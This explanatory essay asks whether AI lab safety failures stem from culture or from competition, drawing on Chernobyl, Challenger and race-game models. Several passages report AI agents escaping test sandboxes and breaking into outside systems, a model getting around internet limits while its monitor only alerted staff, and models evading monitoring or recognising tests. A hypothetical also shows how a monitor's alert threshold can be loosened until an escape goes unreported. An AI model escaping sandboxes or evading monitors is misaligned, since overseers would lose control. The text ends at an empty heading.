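# Whether safety failures at AI labs stem from company culture, and whether regulation alone can fix them

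## What safety culture means, and how the argument reached AI companies

Safety culture is the set of shared habits, beliefs and priorities that determine how an organisation treats danger when nobody is checking. The term comes from nuclear power, and since 2024 departing employees have used it to criticise frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models (typically OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). The criticism grew stronger in the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into outside systems. AI agents are models that carry out long series of actions on computers without a person approving each one.

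People who agree that these failures were serious still disagree about why they happened and whether legislation can prevent future ones. Both disagreements depend on words that the participants use loosely, especially "culture" and "regulation".

### Where the term comes from

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gave the investigation to a panel of experts, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group. The panel introduced the phrase "safety culture" in its first report that year without defining it, but the phrase still spread through the nuclear literature. In 1991, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* defined it as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which makes safety an overriding priority, so that safety issues get "the attention warranted by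 their significance".

This definition is broader than the everyday sense of "culture". The panel called safety culture "attitudinal as well as structural" and divided it into a framework, which managers build, and the response of the staff who work within it. The framework includes pay, and a plant's reward system should not encourage high output at the expense of safety. It also includes legislation, which the panel treated as the national basis of safety culture. Someone who blames a safety failure on "the culture" in this sense could therefore mean bonuses or the law as well as staff attitudes.

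The panel also foresaw that safety culture would be hard to check. Nobody can inspect an attitude, so the panel proposed looking for outward signs, such as whether staff follow a procedure when a quicker method is available. It wrote that good procedures were insufficient "if merely practised mechanically". It expected every organisation that read its advice to answer, "But this is what we do already".

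Chernobyl shows how one accident can support several explanations. In 1986 the panel put most of the blame on the plant's operators. Its revised account, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), kept the general conclusions but shifted some of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design. It also broadened the criticism of safety culture. In a passage that *Much ado about safety culture* (2006) quotes, the panel found a deficient safety culture at the plant and "throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organizations". The Soviet Union had nuclear regulators, and the panel held them partly responsible.

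Later writers have not settled on one meaning. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body, lists several definitions and reports that none is universal. The plainest is "The way we do things around here", which a British employers' federation offered in 1990. The narrow sense, norms and beliefs, is the useful one in the argument about AI companies because it separates culture from other possible causes of safety failures, so people can disagree about which causes were responsible.

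### Four causes that people run together

Besides culture in the narrow sense, a safety failure can come from incentives, formal structure or technical difficulty. Incentives are the rewards and penalties that a company or an employee faces, chiefly money, status and competitive position. Formal structure means boards, written policies, safety teams and the powers they hold. Technical difficulty is the possibility that nobody yet knows how to do the job safely.

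An invented example helps keep them apart. A developer plans to launch a model on Monday. The week before, a team tests the model's hacking ability in a sandbox, a set of computers meant to be sealed off from the outside world. A month earlier, someone connected the sandbox to the internet to download software, and the connection is still there. During the test, the model finds the connection and breaks into a stranger's server.

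If the engineers knew about the connection but had stopped thinking of it as a problem because a dozen earlier tests had run that way without incident, the fault is cultural. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, called this process normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept a warning sign as normal because earlier breaches did no visible harm. At NASA the sign was trouble with rubber seals in the booster rockets. A few engineers kept warning about launches in the cold, but their warnings did not stop the launch.

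In a second version of the story, the engineers are worried about the connection, but closing it and repeating the tests would take a week, a rival launches on Wednesday, and everyone in the room holds shares. Here the fault lies in the incentives. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, made a similar complaint when she said the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2026). She was referring to advertising in ChatGPT, so her remark is not evidence about sandboxes, but the mechanism she described could operate there too.

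Or an engineer does object, but the test goes ahead anyway. The company's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. It covers launches but not the tests that come before them. The safety team can advise the head of product but cannot overrule him, and the board hears about the matter afterwards. The fault is structural, because the staff care and the schedule has slack, but nobody has the authority to stop the test.

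In the last version, the staff are careful and have time, and the safety team has a veto. They know about the connection, have restricted it to a single download service, and have checked the restriction. Better morale would not stop the model from getting through, because it combines two features of that service that each work as intended. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a review of industrial disasters for people who build AI, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) stress that accidents of this sort happen without any single part failing.

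Calling one of these the cause means claiming that the break-in would not have happened if that one thing had been different. In a real incident, several factors can meet that condition, so two honest investigators with the same logs can name different causes.

Kroll and colleagues treat incentives, constant rush and the suppression of bad news as separate hazards, but they describe each as shaping the others. They warn against thinking of culture as something managers can install, like an operating system. In their account, culture is a kind of permission that lets a junior engineer overrule a senior one. Whether the junior engineer's decision holds depends on incentives and authority, specifically on whether the company has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one.

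Culture and incentives are therefore hard to separate in practice. An engineer may have stopped noticing the sandbox's open connection because, for three years, her manager wanted her to work on other things whenever she noticed a problem. One rough test is to ask whether the company would still leave the sandbox connected if it had no rivals and no launch date. If it would, the habit has become part of the company's culture, and if it would quickly close the connection, the cause was commercial pressure.

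### Kinds of regulation

"Regulation" is as loose a word as "culture". It covers at least five legal instruments, and each would bear on the invented case differently.

Prescriptive rules name the measure that a company must take. For example, a rule might require that a sandbox holding a model capable of hacking have no route to the internet. An inspector can check such a rule in an afternoon, but legislators have to foresee the danger and keep up with the engineering. The nuclear panel wanted regulators' requirements to be clear "but not so prescriptive as to set undue constraints", because it held that the main responsibility for safety rests with whoever runs the plant.

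Management-based regulation requires a company to write its own safety plan, follow it and document that it did so, but leaves the technical measures to the company. Some American state law leans this way. According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. The characteristic weakness of this approach is paper compliance, where a company meets the documented requirements without changing its practice. The developer in the invented case, for example, might well have a safety plan that mentions network isolation and marks it as done.

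Licensing forbids an activity until the state has approved it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a bill introduced in the United States at the end of 2026, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. How well licensing works depends heavily on which activity needs the licence, since approval at release would come too late to prevent a break-in during testing. It also depends on the state knowing what it wants. In June 2026 the US government began holding back new models under a testing programme that was voluntary on paper. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written by a former White House staff member, objected that nobody, including officials, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

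Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes the CLAIM Act, a draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan that would let people sue a developer when its AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. The stranger who owned the server would have a case. The threat of a lawsuit leaves the company free to choose its own precautions, but it deters less when nobody can trace the harm or when the damage exceeds what the company could pay.

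Disclosure rules only require a company to tell somebody what it is doing or what went wrong, and don't by themselves fix the problem. Their value depends on what customers, journalists, courts and legislators do with the information, and on how engineers behave when they know outsiders will read the incident report.

Actual proposals mix these. Anthropic's draft federal bill would combine published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection, regular reviews by outside evaluators and a narrow power for the Commerce Department to halt a model, only with a federal judge's approval (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). A Senate draft from September 2026 pairs a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, with a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Congress had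 passed none of these by early December. Where no such law applies, companies regulate themselves, setting and enforcing their own rules with no legal penalty for breaking them.

### What causes the failures, and whether law is enough

Knowing whether culture or competition causes safety failures is not enough to decide whether law is the right remedy, because law might help change a bad culture and might fail to restrain competition.

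In the version of the invented case where the engineers had stopped noticing the open connection, the fault is cultural. A law that made them report every such connection to an outside inspector within two days, and protected whoever filed the report, might change the habit fairly quickly. The nuclear panel similarly thought that legislation, backed by regulators with enough staff and power, could foster national climates in which attention to safety is an everyday concern. But in the version where a rival launches on Wednesday, the same law would not remove the commercial pressure behind the decision if the fine for leaving a sandbox connected is smaller than the value of a week's lead, or if the rival works in a country where the law does not apply.

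A rule that binds every competitor equally and carries serious penalties removes the advantage of cutting corners on safety. But at a company whose staff regard it as a nuisance, the same rule may produce only well-kept paperwork. The effect depends on the type of law and how strictly it is enforced, so a person can consistently believe that culture causes safety failures and that law is the best way to change that culture.

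Few people claim that regulation alone is enough. David Robinson, whose essay on leaving OpenAI made the case about culture famous, wrote that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws" (quoted in People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*). But he also said in a radio interview that government could make airport-style redundancy an expectation (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026), which puts him closer to the legislators than his slogan suggests. Anthropic's bill, meanwhile, protects whistleblowers, a provision that makes little sense unless its drafters think that what happens inside companies matters.

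People still disagree about whether culture or law matters more and which must come first, so refuting the claim that law alone is enough settles almost nothing. Those who put culture first fear that companies that don't take the danger seriously will treat any rule as paperwork. Advocates of putting law first answer that a company that becomes careful on its own will fall behind its rivals and then soon abandon its new habits.

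### From the first resignations to the end of 2026

- May 2024: Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems act as people intend), resigned with a complaint about its "safety culture", as Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported.
- August 2024: Fortune (2024) named the co-founder John Schulman and seven others who had left OpenAI after him.
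- October 2024: Miles Brundage, who led a policy team there, left too, according to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*.
- February 2026: Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with the warning that "the world is in peril", which Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quoted.
- April 2026: Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model whose hacking ability alarmed American security officials, as Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, recount.
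- June 2026: President Trump invited developers to submit models for testing before release, in an order that, Kahn and Forlini note, expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.
- July 2026: OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- September 2026: six technology companies promised the White House that they would "self-police", in the phrase that Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* used.
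- October 2026: Robinson published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic, as The Indian Express reported.
- November 2026: Democrats won both houses of Congress in an election in which AI weighed heavily with voters, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- December 2026: Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress and reported a White House deadline of 31 December for developers to hire outside safety auditors.

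## The case that company culture is the root cause

David Robinson gave this view its best-known statement in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He thinks rules don't go deep enough, though he wrote some of OpenAI's himself. In his three and a half years there, he led the safety team's transparency work and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He also led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, according to *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, a long account of the essay in the Israeli newspaper Globes.

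Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes his job as explaining the models to outsiders on behalf of the people who build them. He is not an engineer himself, and the piece adds that he joined in 2023 sceptical of both triumphal and apocalyptic talk about AI.

### Robinson's argument

Robinson starts from how OpenAI grew, writing that the company "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI calls this method iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. Robinson told NPR's Scott Simon, in an interview that WBOI republished, that it worked well for chatbots. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, the harm is usually small and the company can fix the next version.

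He objects that finding faults by letting them happen "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. The failures also get worse as the models become more capable. Eventually one might be irreversible, leaving no chance to fix it in the next version. The first attempt therefore has to be much closer to perfect than software companies are used to.

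A hypothetical example shows how demanding this is. Suppose each launch carries a 5 percent chance of a serious failure. Over 12 launches, the number Robinson wrote reports for, the chance of at least one serious failure is about 46 percent. A company can tolerate that if a serious failure means a week of embarrassment. If it means permanent loss of control over an AI system, the company might want the total risk below 1 percent, which would limit the risk per launch to about 1 in 1,200. A company can't reduce that risk from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,200 by fixing whatever went wrong last time, because most of the failures that matter have not happened yet.

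Robinson's argument is conditional, but much of the press coverage dropped the condition. Headlines quoted Robinson saying "the time for trial and error is over", but the full sentence in Asianet Newsable begins "If this is the situation". Globes connects the passage to a warning from Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Someone who thinks Christiano is wrong can agree that trial and error produces failures and that they are getting worse, but still want to keep the method with better safeguards.

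Robinson uses culture to explain why OpenAI keeps using a method that no longer suits its products. The moment needs humility, he wrote, which "isn't natural for people who have succeeded through their extreme confidence". In another passage that Mint quotes, he traced the company's approach to safety back to "unimpeded optimism" that it could deal with trouble as it came. He also reported that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with professional experience of keeping aircraft safe, running a nuclear reactor or preventing a financial collapse. He worries about what his former colleagues take for granted, but he doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith. They "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", according to the passage in Deccan Chronicle.

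Robinson cited the summer's break-in at Hugging Face and a failure that followed it as evidence. OpenAI improved its security after the break-in, but a model in training then got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system should have shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff. Robinson added that Anthropic had admitted to accidentally switching off some of its own safeguards through wrong settings. Globes reports that he attributed these failures less to unusual lapses at one company than to a workplace that moves fast and improvises. Each incident is weak evidence by itself, since a careful team can also get a setting wrong, but they carry more weight together because a careful team would normally test a shutdown mechanism before depending on it.

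Robinson said that AI companies should rely more on safety expertise from other fields, so that they run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Engadget, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He also said that before they build much more capable systems, they need new science to make sure that models behave safely when nobody is watching. Current tests can't establish this, he argued, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave accordingly.

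The essay is about culture, but its demand for new science addresses a technical problem. A humble and cautious company would still not know how to make a model trustworthy when no one is observing it, and its culture would affect only whether it waits for a solution.

### Where he stands on outside pressure

Robinson's remark about looking deeper than rules and laws makes him sound like an opponent of regulation, and news outlets differed on whether he had called for it. Tom's Hardware wrote that he "didn't talk about rules and regulations", while Engadget reported in its headline that he wanted AI regulated like nuclear power, although the passage it quoted was about how companies should run themselves.

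In explaining why he left, Robinson said he had considered staying to push for change from inside, Globes reports. But he and his colleagues were so busy moving from one launch to the next that they hardly had time to consider deep changes, let alone make them. He concluded that OpenAI and its competitors needed stronger outside pressure to give them a real incentive to invest in safety. Talking Points Memo sums up his interview with the journalist Ezra Klein as an argument that government regulation is required. Robinson therefore blames culture for the problem and wants outsiders to help fix it.

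The same explanation complicates Robinson's diagnosis. If the launch schedule leaves staff no time to think, the schedule itself needs explaining, and rivals and investors are obvious possible causes. Robinson uses "culture" in roughly the nuclear panel's wide sense, which includes what managers reward. If the word means only norms and beliefs, his essay describes both a culture and a commercial race without showing which came first.

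### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The confidence Robinson describes doesn't by itself explain how a group of careful engineers comes to accept a danger that would have alarmed them a few years earlier. Diane Vaughan's concept of the normalisation of deviance offers a mechanism, based on the Challenger disaster, which could happen without anyone being reckless.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Morton Thiokol had built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments. At each joint, a rubber O-ring kept the burning gas inside, and a second ring behind it served as a backup. The designers assumed that hot gas would never damage the rings, but from the second shuttle flight onward, engineers who took the used boosters apart sometimes found such damage.

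| Date | What engineers found | How NASA and Thiokol treated it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 1.3 mm into a primary ring about 7 mm thick | They blamed small holes in the heat-resistant putty that shielded the ring, and flew again in March |
| December 1982 | Tests had shown that the joint opened slightly under pressure, so the backup ring might not seal | NASA listed the joint as having no dependable backup; in March 1983 managers waived the rule that required one |
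| February 1984 | Gas had damaged rings in two joints | Thiokol calculated that the damage could reach 2.29 mm at most; a ring with 2.41 mm cut away had still sealed in a laboratory test, so they saw no reason to stop |
| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, soot behind a primary ring showed that gas had got past it | Thiokol's engineers suspected the cold, and rated the condition undesirable but acceptable |
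| April 1985 | Gas had burned through a primary ring near the nozzle and damaged the backup too | NASA's booster office formally barred further launches, and its manager waived the bar before every later flight |

An analysis supported each decision, and each shuttle returned safely, but the standard for acceptable damage had loosened. In 1981 any damage surprised engineers and needed explaining. By 1985 they expected damage and asked only whether it was within the range they had seen before. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that the rings were never supposed to erode. He saw the erosion as a sign that something was wrong, and argued that nobody could infer safety from the fact that it had stopped partway through.

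On the evening of 27 January, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a teleconference with NASA staff in Alabama and Florida. The engineers recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the ring temperature on the coldest flight so far. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, replied that the data did not show cold caused the leaks. Some evidence supported him, since gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C). He also asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

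Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. A senior manager told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended the launch. The officials who made the final decision the next morning never heard about the argument, and the launch went ahead at an air temperature of 36°F (2°C).

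By that evening, four years of accepted damage had reversed the burden of proof, and the engineers who wanted to stop had to prove that the launch was unsafe. They had only a few inconsistent data points and a bad feeling. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had begun her research expecting to find that they broke them to keep to the schedule. They had recorded every anomaly, analysed it and signed it off in a formal review.

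Her explanation covers more than norms and beliefs. She also described years in which NASA had promised more flights than its budget could comfortably support, until working under pressure came to seem normal. The commission devoted a full chapter to the flight schedule. Even the standard example of a cultural failure therefore involved commercial and political pressure.

### The same mechanism in an AI company

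In September 2026, Barkett and co-authors applied mechanisms of this kind to AI development and claimed that an AI developer could comply fully with its rules and still cause a catastrophe. The shuttle record shows how that could happen. A safety rule applies to categories such as "anomaly" or "critical incident", and somebody has to decide whether an event fits. NASA's rules required engineers to deal with anomalies, and the engineers did so by classifying them as acceptable.

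In a hypothetical case, a developer's monitoring software raises an alert whenever an agent probes the edge of its sandbox. Staff spend a whole afternoon on the first alert, find that the agent did no harm, and record the behaviour as known. After the fiftieth alert, someone raises the threshold so that the software reports only longer attempts, and writes a sensible explanation. An auditor would find a policy and a signed decision. The company then tests a more capable model, which escapes in one short attempt that the software doesn't report.

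AI companies see enough warnings for this to happen. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including attempts to escape sandboxes and evade monitoring. It adds that Anthropic disclosed an escape attempt in 1.5 percent of test runs of its Opus 5.5 model. Publishing the figure could be a sign of vigilance or the first step towards treating that rate as normal. Which it is depends on whether the company set a limit in advance and what it does when a model exceeds it.

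In one respect the danger is greater for AI than it was for the shuttle. NASA flew much the same joint every time, so a safe flight provided at least some evidence about the next one, as long as the weather was similar. AI developers change the product itself with each new model, so twenty harmless escape attempts by last year's model provide little evidence about a new one that is better at escaping.

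The comparison is also weaker because Vaughan's mechanism works through formal reviews, in which people look at a warning and agree to accept it. At a company that runs tests every day with little review, staff may never have noticed the warning because they were careless or overworked. The remedy there is to have people check the alerts, whereas NASA already had plenty of review and needed someone to challenge its standards.

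The larger weakness in Barkett and co-authors' case is that they argue by analogy from selected disasters, with no comparison group. They show that a pattern from past accidents could also occur in AI development, but they can't show how often it leads to disaster, because their sample leaves out organisations that tolerated warning signs without a disaster following.

The Challenger engineers made a similar mistake on the eve of the launch. They looked mainly at the flights with damaged rings, which had happened in both cold and warm weather, so temperature seemed to make little difference. The danger of cold became clear when the commission later added the flights without damage. Rings were damaged on only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or warmer, but on all 4 flights at 63°F (17°C) or colder.

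For AI companies, the equivalent of the undamaged flights would be developers, or projects within one developer, where staff got used to the same kinds of warnings and nothing went wrong. If nearly every engineering organisation waives some of its own limits, normalisation is part of ordinary work and can't by itself explain why one company had a disaster and another didn't. The shuttle completed 24 missions before Challenger's last flight, most of them after NASA began accepting damaged O-rings.

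### What would count against the view

Culture can explain almost any failure after the fact. If staff ignored a warning, they were complacent. If they saw no warning, they weren't looking hard enough. If they objected and were overruled, the company didn't listen to dissent. An explanation that would fit whatever happened gives no reason to prefer it to a rival, so anyone who blames culture should be able to name evidence that would change their mind.

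An incident's records are the best place to check whether staff had normalised the danger. If they had, the records should contain earlier examples of the same warning, signs that someone noticed them, and a limit that loosened over time, as NASA's files did. If the logs of an AI incident show that the model used a route nobody had seen or could reasonably have predicted, normalisation didn't cause it. If they show that engineers were still alarmed and managers overruled them to meet a launch date, incentives are the better explanation. Defenders of the cultural view might answer that a company which overrules alarmed engineers has a bad culture, but they would then be giving up the narrow meaning of culture that made their claim testable.

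Another test is to compare companies. If norms and beliefs are the root cause, developers with clearly different attitudes to safety should have different rates of failure, even though they face the same rivals. The comparison would have to allow for how much each one tests and discloses, or the most honest company would look the worst. Robinson's point about Anthropic's disabled safeguards complicates his argument. Anthropic presents itself as the more cautious company, and if it makes the same kinds of mistake, the cause is probably something that both companies share. That could be Silicon Valley's culture, as Robinson would say, but it could also be their shared market or the technical problem that neither has solved. Studying a developer with a different background or less commercial pressure would help more in separating these explanations.

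The fairest test would measure culture before anything goes wrong. An independent researcher could survey staff anonymously, asking whether they had seen a colleague stop a test and what had happened to that colleague, then see whether the companies with worse answers had more incidents. If they did not, the cultural explanation would be much weaker. Robinson's claim about hiring is even easier to check, since OpenAI knows how many of its staff have worked in aviation or nuclear safety. An accurate count would confirm the gap in experience but would not show that it had caused any failure.

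Even if culture is the root cause, knowing this may not help managers much. Kroll and colleagues warn that nobody can install a culture and count on its effects, which is a problem for Robinson's proposal to bring in experts from other industries. A nuclear engineer brings habits that made sense in a plant where procedures change slowly and the operator has the authority to shut down the reactor. At an AI company, she might get a team and a veto, or she might write memos that nobody has time to read. If the launch schedule stays as it is, she may have no more opportunity to change the company than Robinson says he had.

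## The case that competition is the root cause and binding law the remedy

David Robinson said that he and his colleagues at OpenAI were too busy with launches to reconsider how the company worked. People who blame competition argue that rivals set the schedule for those launches. A developer that spends an extra month on safety gives its competitors a month, and customers and investors go to whoever has the better model. A careful company then has to fall behind or become less careful. If they are right, competition causes the hurried habits Robinson describes. Hiring more cautious people would change little, because they would soon face the same pressure, and only a rule that binds every competitor would help.

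Mark, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a company that invests more in safety releases its models later and loses customers. It may then lose the investors who would have paid for the computing power to train its next model. Mark calls this a collective action problem, meaning that all the companies would gain if they all held back, but none gains by holding back alone. As evidence, Mark cites Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause and OpenAI's cuts to testing time before releases. Mark proposes an industry body supervised by a government agency, like those that police American stockbrokers, with the power to make every member let experts attack its models before release.

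### A model of the race

The theory that competition causes safety failures is older than OpenAI. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out how far teams would cut their precautions if each wanted to build the first powerful AI.

In their model, each of n teams has some level of capability and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus s, wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working system is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's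 success is as bad as a disaster. Capability varies randomly between 0 and a maximum, µ. The larger µ is, the more the outcome depends on capability rather than on who takes the fewest precautions.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, since the prize exists only if the system works. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if this team wins, which happens one time in n, so it costs ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

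s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if µ is at least e × n. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

With µ and enmity (e) both at 1, two teams settle at a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50 percent chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk disappears for two teams and drops to 60 percent for five. Nobody has measured µ or e for real companies, so these figures aren't forecasts, but they show that teams can end up in great danger even when they all dislike disaster and calculate correctly.

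In the two-team case, the risk rises from 50 to about 67 percent if each team knows the other's capability, because a leader with a rival close behind has more reason to cut precautions. This is a small reason for caution about regulating AI by disclosure, since a rule that made companies publish how capable their unreleased models are might intensify the race. The result doesn't apply to a rule that made them publish their safety failures.

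The model also limits the argument it supports. When skill matters enough, every team chooses complete safety even though it is still racing, so competition is dangerous only if skipping precautions gives a team a real advantage. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, merging teams and agreeing to leave the dangerous equilibrium, and didn't conclude that governments must legislate. People who favour binding law think such an agreement would collapse without penalties, but the model can't test that because it has no regulator.

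### The money at stake

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, in what CBS News called the largest initial public offering in history (*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The company's revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). SpaceX, which has merged with Elon Musk's xAI, had raised $85.7 billion in June.

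The table compares Anthropic with OpenAI. Anthropic's figures come from the offering and its filings, as reported in News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) and two Mint articles, *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* and *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*. OpenAI's figures are less certain because it is still private. They come from Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), which relied on Bloomberg, and Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which relied on CNBC. Both companies had raised large sums before November, including OpenAI's $122 billion in March.

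| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation, November 2026 | About $1.75 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Money raised in November 2026 | $81.3 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a private sale alongside it | $15 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | About $17 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $567 million | $10.9 billion, before the cost of staff shares |

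These companies have also promised to spend far more than they earn. According to A News, Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure, with roughly $70 billion due within a year. That is about $8 billion every six weeks, whether or not the company has a new model to sell. Models don't bring in much money for long. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old.

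The staff have a personal financial interest too. Everyone in the room held shares in the invented sandbox case, and this is nearly true at Anthropic. Mint cites an estimate that about 2,800 employees hold vested shares worth at least $1 million before tax, and a Reuters estimate that chief executive Dario Amodei's stake is worth about $20 billion.

Anthropic told investors in a prospectus that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, according to Yeni Şafak. This supports the argument that competition penalizes caution, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A prospectus lists nearly everything that could hurt the share price, because leaving something out is legally risky, and the warning doesn't show that Anthropic ever skipped a precaution to keep up.

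Anthropic also has enough cash to survive a slow year. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, thezvi calculates that the company still had about $131 billion in June of the $141 billion it had raised. If competition pushes Anthropic to hurry, the reason is fear of falling behind, which constrains managers less than the threat of bankruptcy would.

### A worked example

In this invented example, two labs are racing. Finishing first is worth 100 and finishing second is worth 20. Each lab can carry out a slow safety step or skip it.

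If both labs take the step or both skip it, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one skips it, that lab's chance rises to 80 percent and the other's falls to 20 percent. Skipping the step also raises a lab's own risk of an accident from 1 percent to 5 percent. In an accident, the lab loses 40 and outsiders lose 1,000.

When both labs are careful, each can expect 59.6, which is half of 100 plus half of 20, minus 0.4 for the 1 percent chance of losing 40. The same calculation gives the other results.

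| What the lab can expect | Rival is careful | Rival skips the step |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 59.6 | 35.6 |
| Lab skips the step | 82 | 58 |

Skipping the step raises a lab's payoff by 22.4 whatever its rival does, because the better chance of finishing first adds 24 and the extra accident risk subtracts only 1.6. Both labs therefore skip it and get 58 each, although they would have got 59.6 each if both had taken it.

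Outsiders lose far more from the race than the labs do. A careful lab causes outsiders an expected loss of 10, and a careless one causes 50. Two careless labs therefore cause a total loss of 100 instead of 20, so the race leaves the public 80 worse off and each lab 1.6 worse off. The labs would have only a weak selfish reason to make a binding agreement with each other, even if they could.

Suppose a law imposes a fine, F, on any lab that skips the step, and the regulator catches offenders with probability p. The fine deters a lab if p × F exceeds 22.4. If the regulator catches one offender in five, the fine has to exceed 112, which is more than the prize for finishing first. If it catches four in five, a fine just over 28 is enough. Better inspection may therefore change labs' behaviour more than a very high maximum fine.

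A lab might also choose not to skip the step because its people care about strangers. Let w be the weight it gives to outsiders' losses relative to its own, where 0 is complete indifference and 1 is equal weight. Skipping the step raises the chance of a loss of 1,000 by 4 percentage points, which adds 40 to the expected loss. The lab will keep the step without any law if 40 × w exceeds 22.4, so w must be above 0.56, a weight few companies with shareholders could openly promise.

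The two influences add up. A lab holds back if

pF + 40w > 22.4

so law and culture can partly substitute for each other. A lab with w = 0.3 gets 12 from its own conscience and needs only another 10.4 from the law. If the fine is 40 and the regulator catches one offender in five, the law supplies 8, the total is 20, and the lab still skips the step. If insiders who speak up raise the detection rate to two in five, the law supplies 16, the total is 28, and the lab holds back. Nobody has changed the fine or the lab's values.

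The conclusion depends heavily on how much faster a lab moves by skipping the step. If skipping it raised the lab's chance of finishing first by only 2 percentage points instead of 30, the gain would be 1.6, exactly equal to the extra loss from accidents, and the lab would have no incentive to skip it. Some real failures may also bring no net gain. A contractor who connects a test environment to the internet by mistake doesn't put any lab ahead. Someone who blames competition can still argue that rushed people make more mistakes, but the worked example doesn't show that.

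### Why companies shouldn't grade themselves

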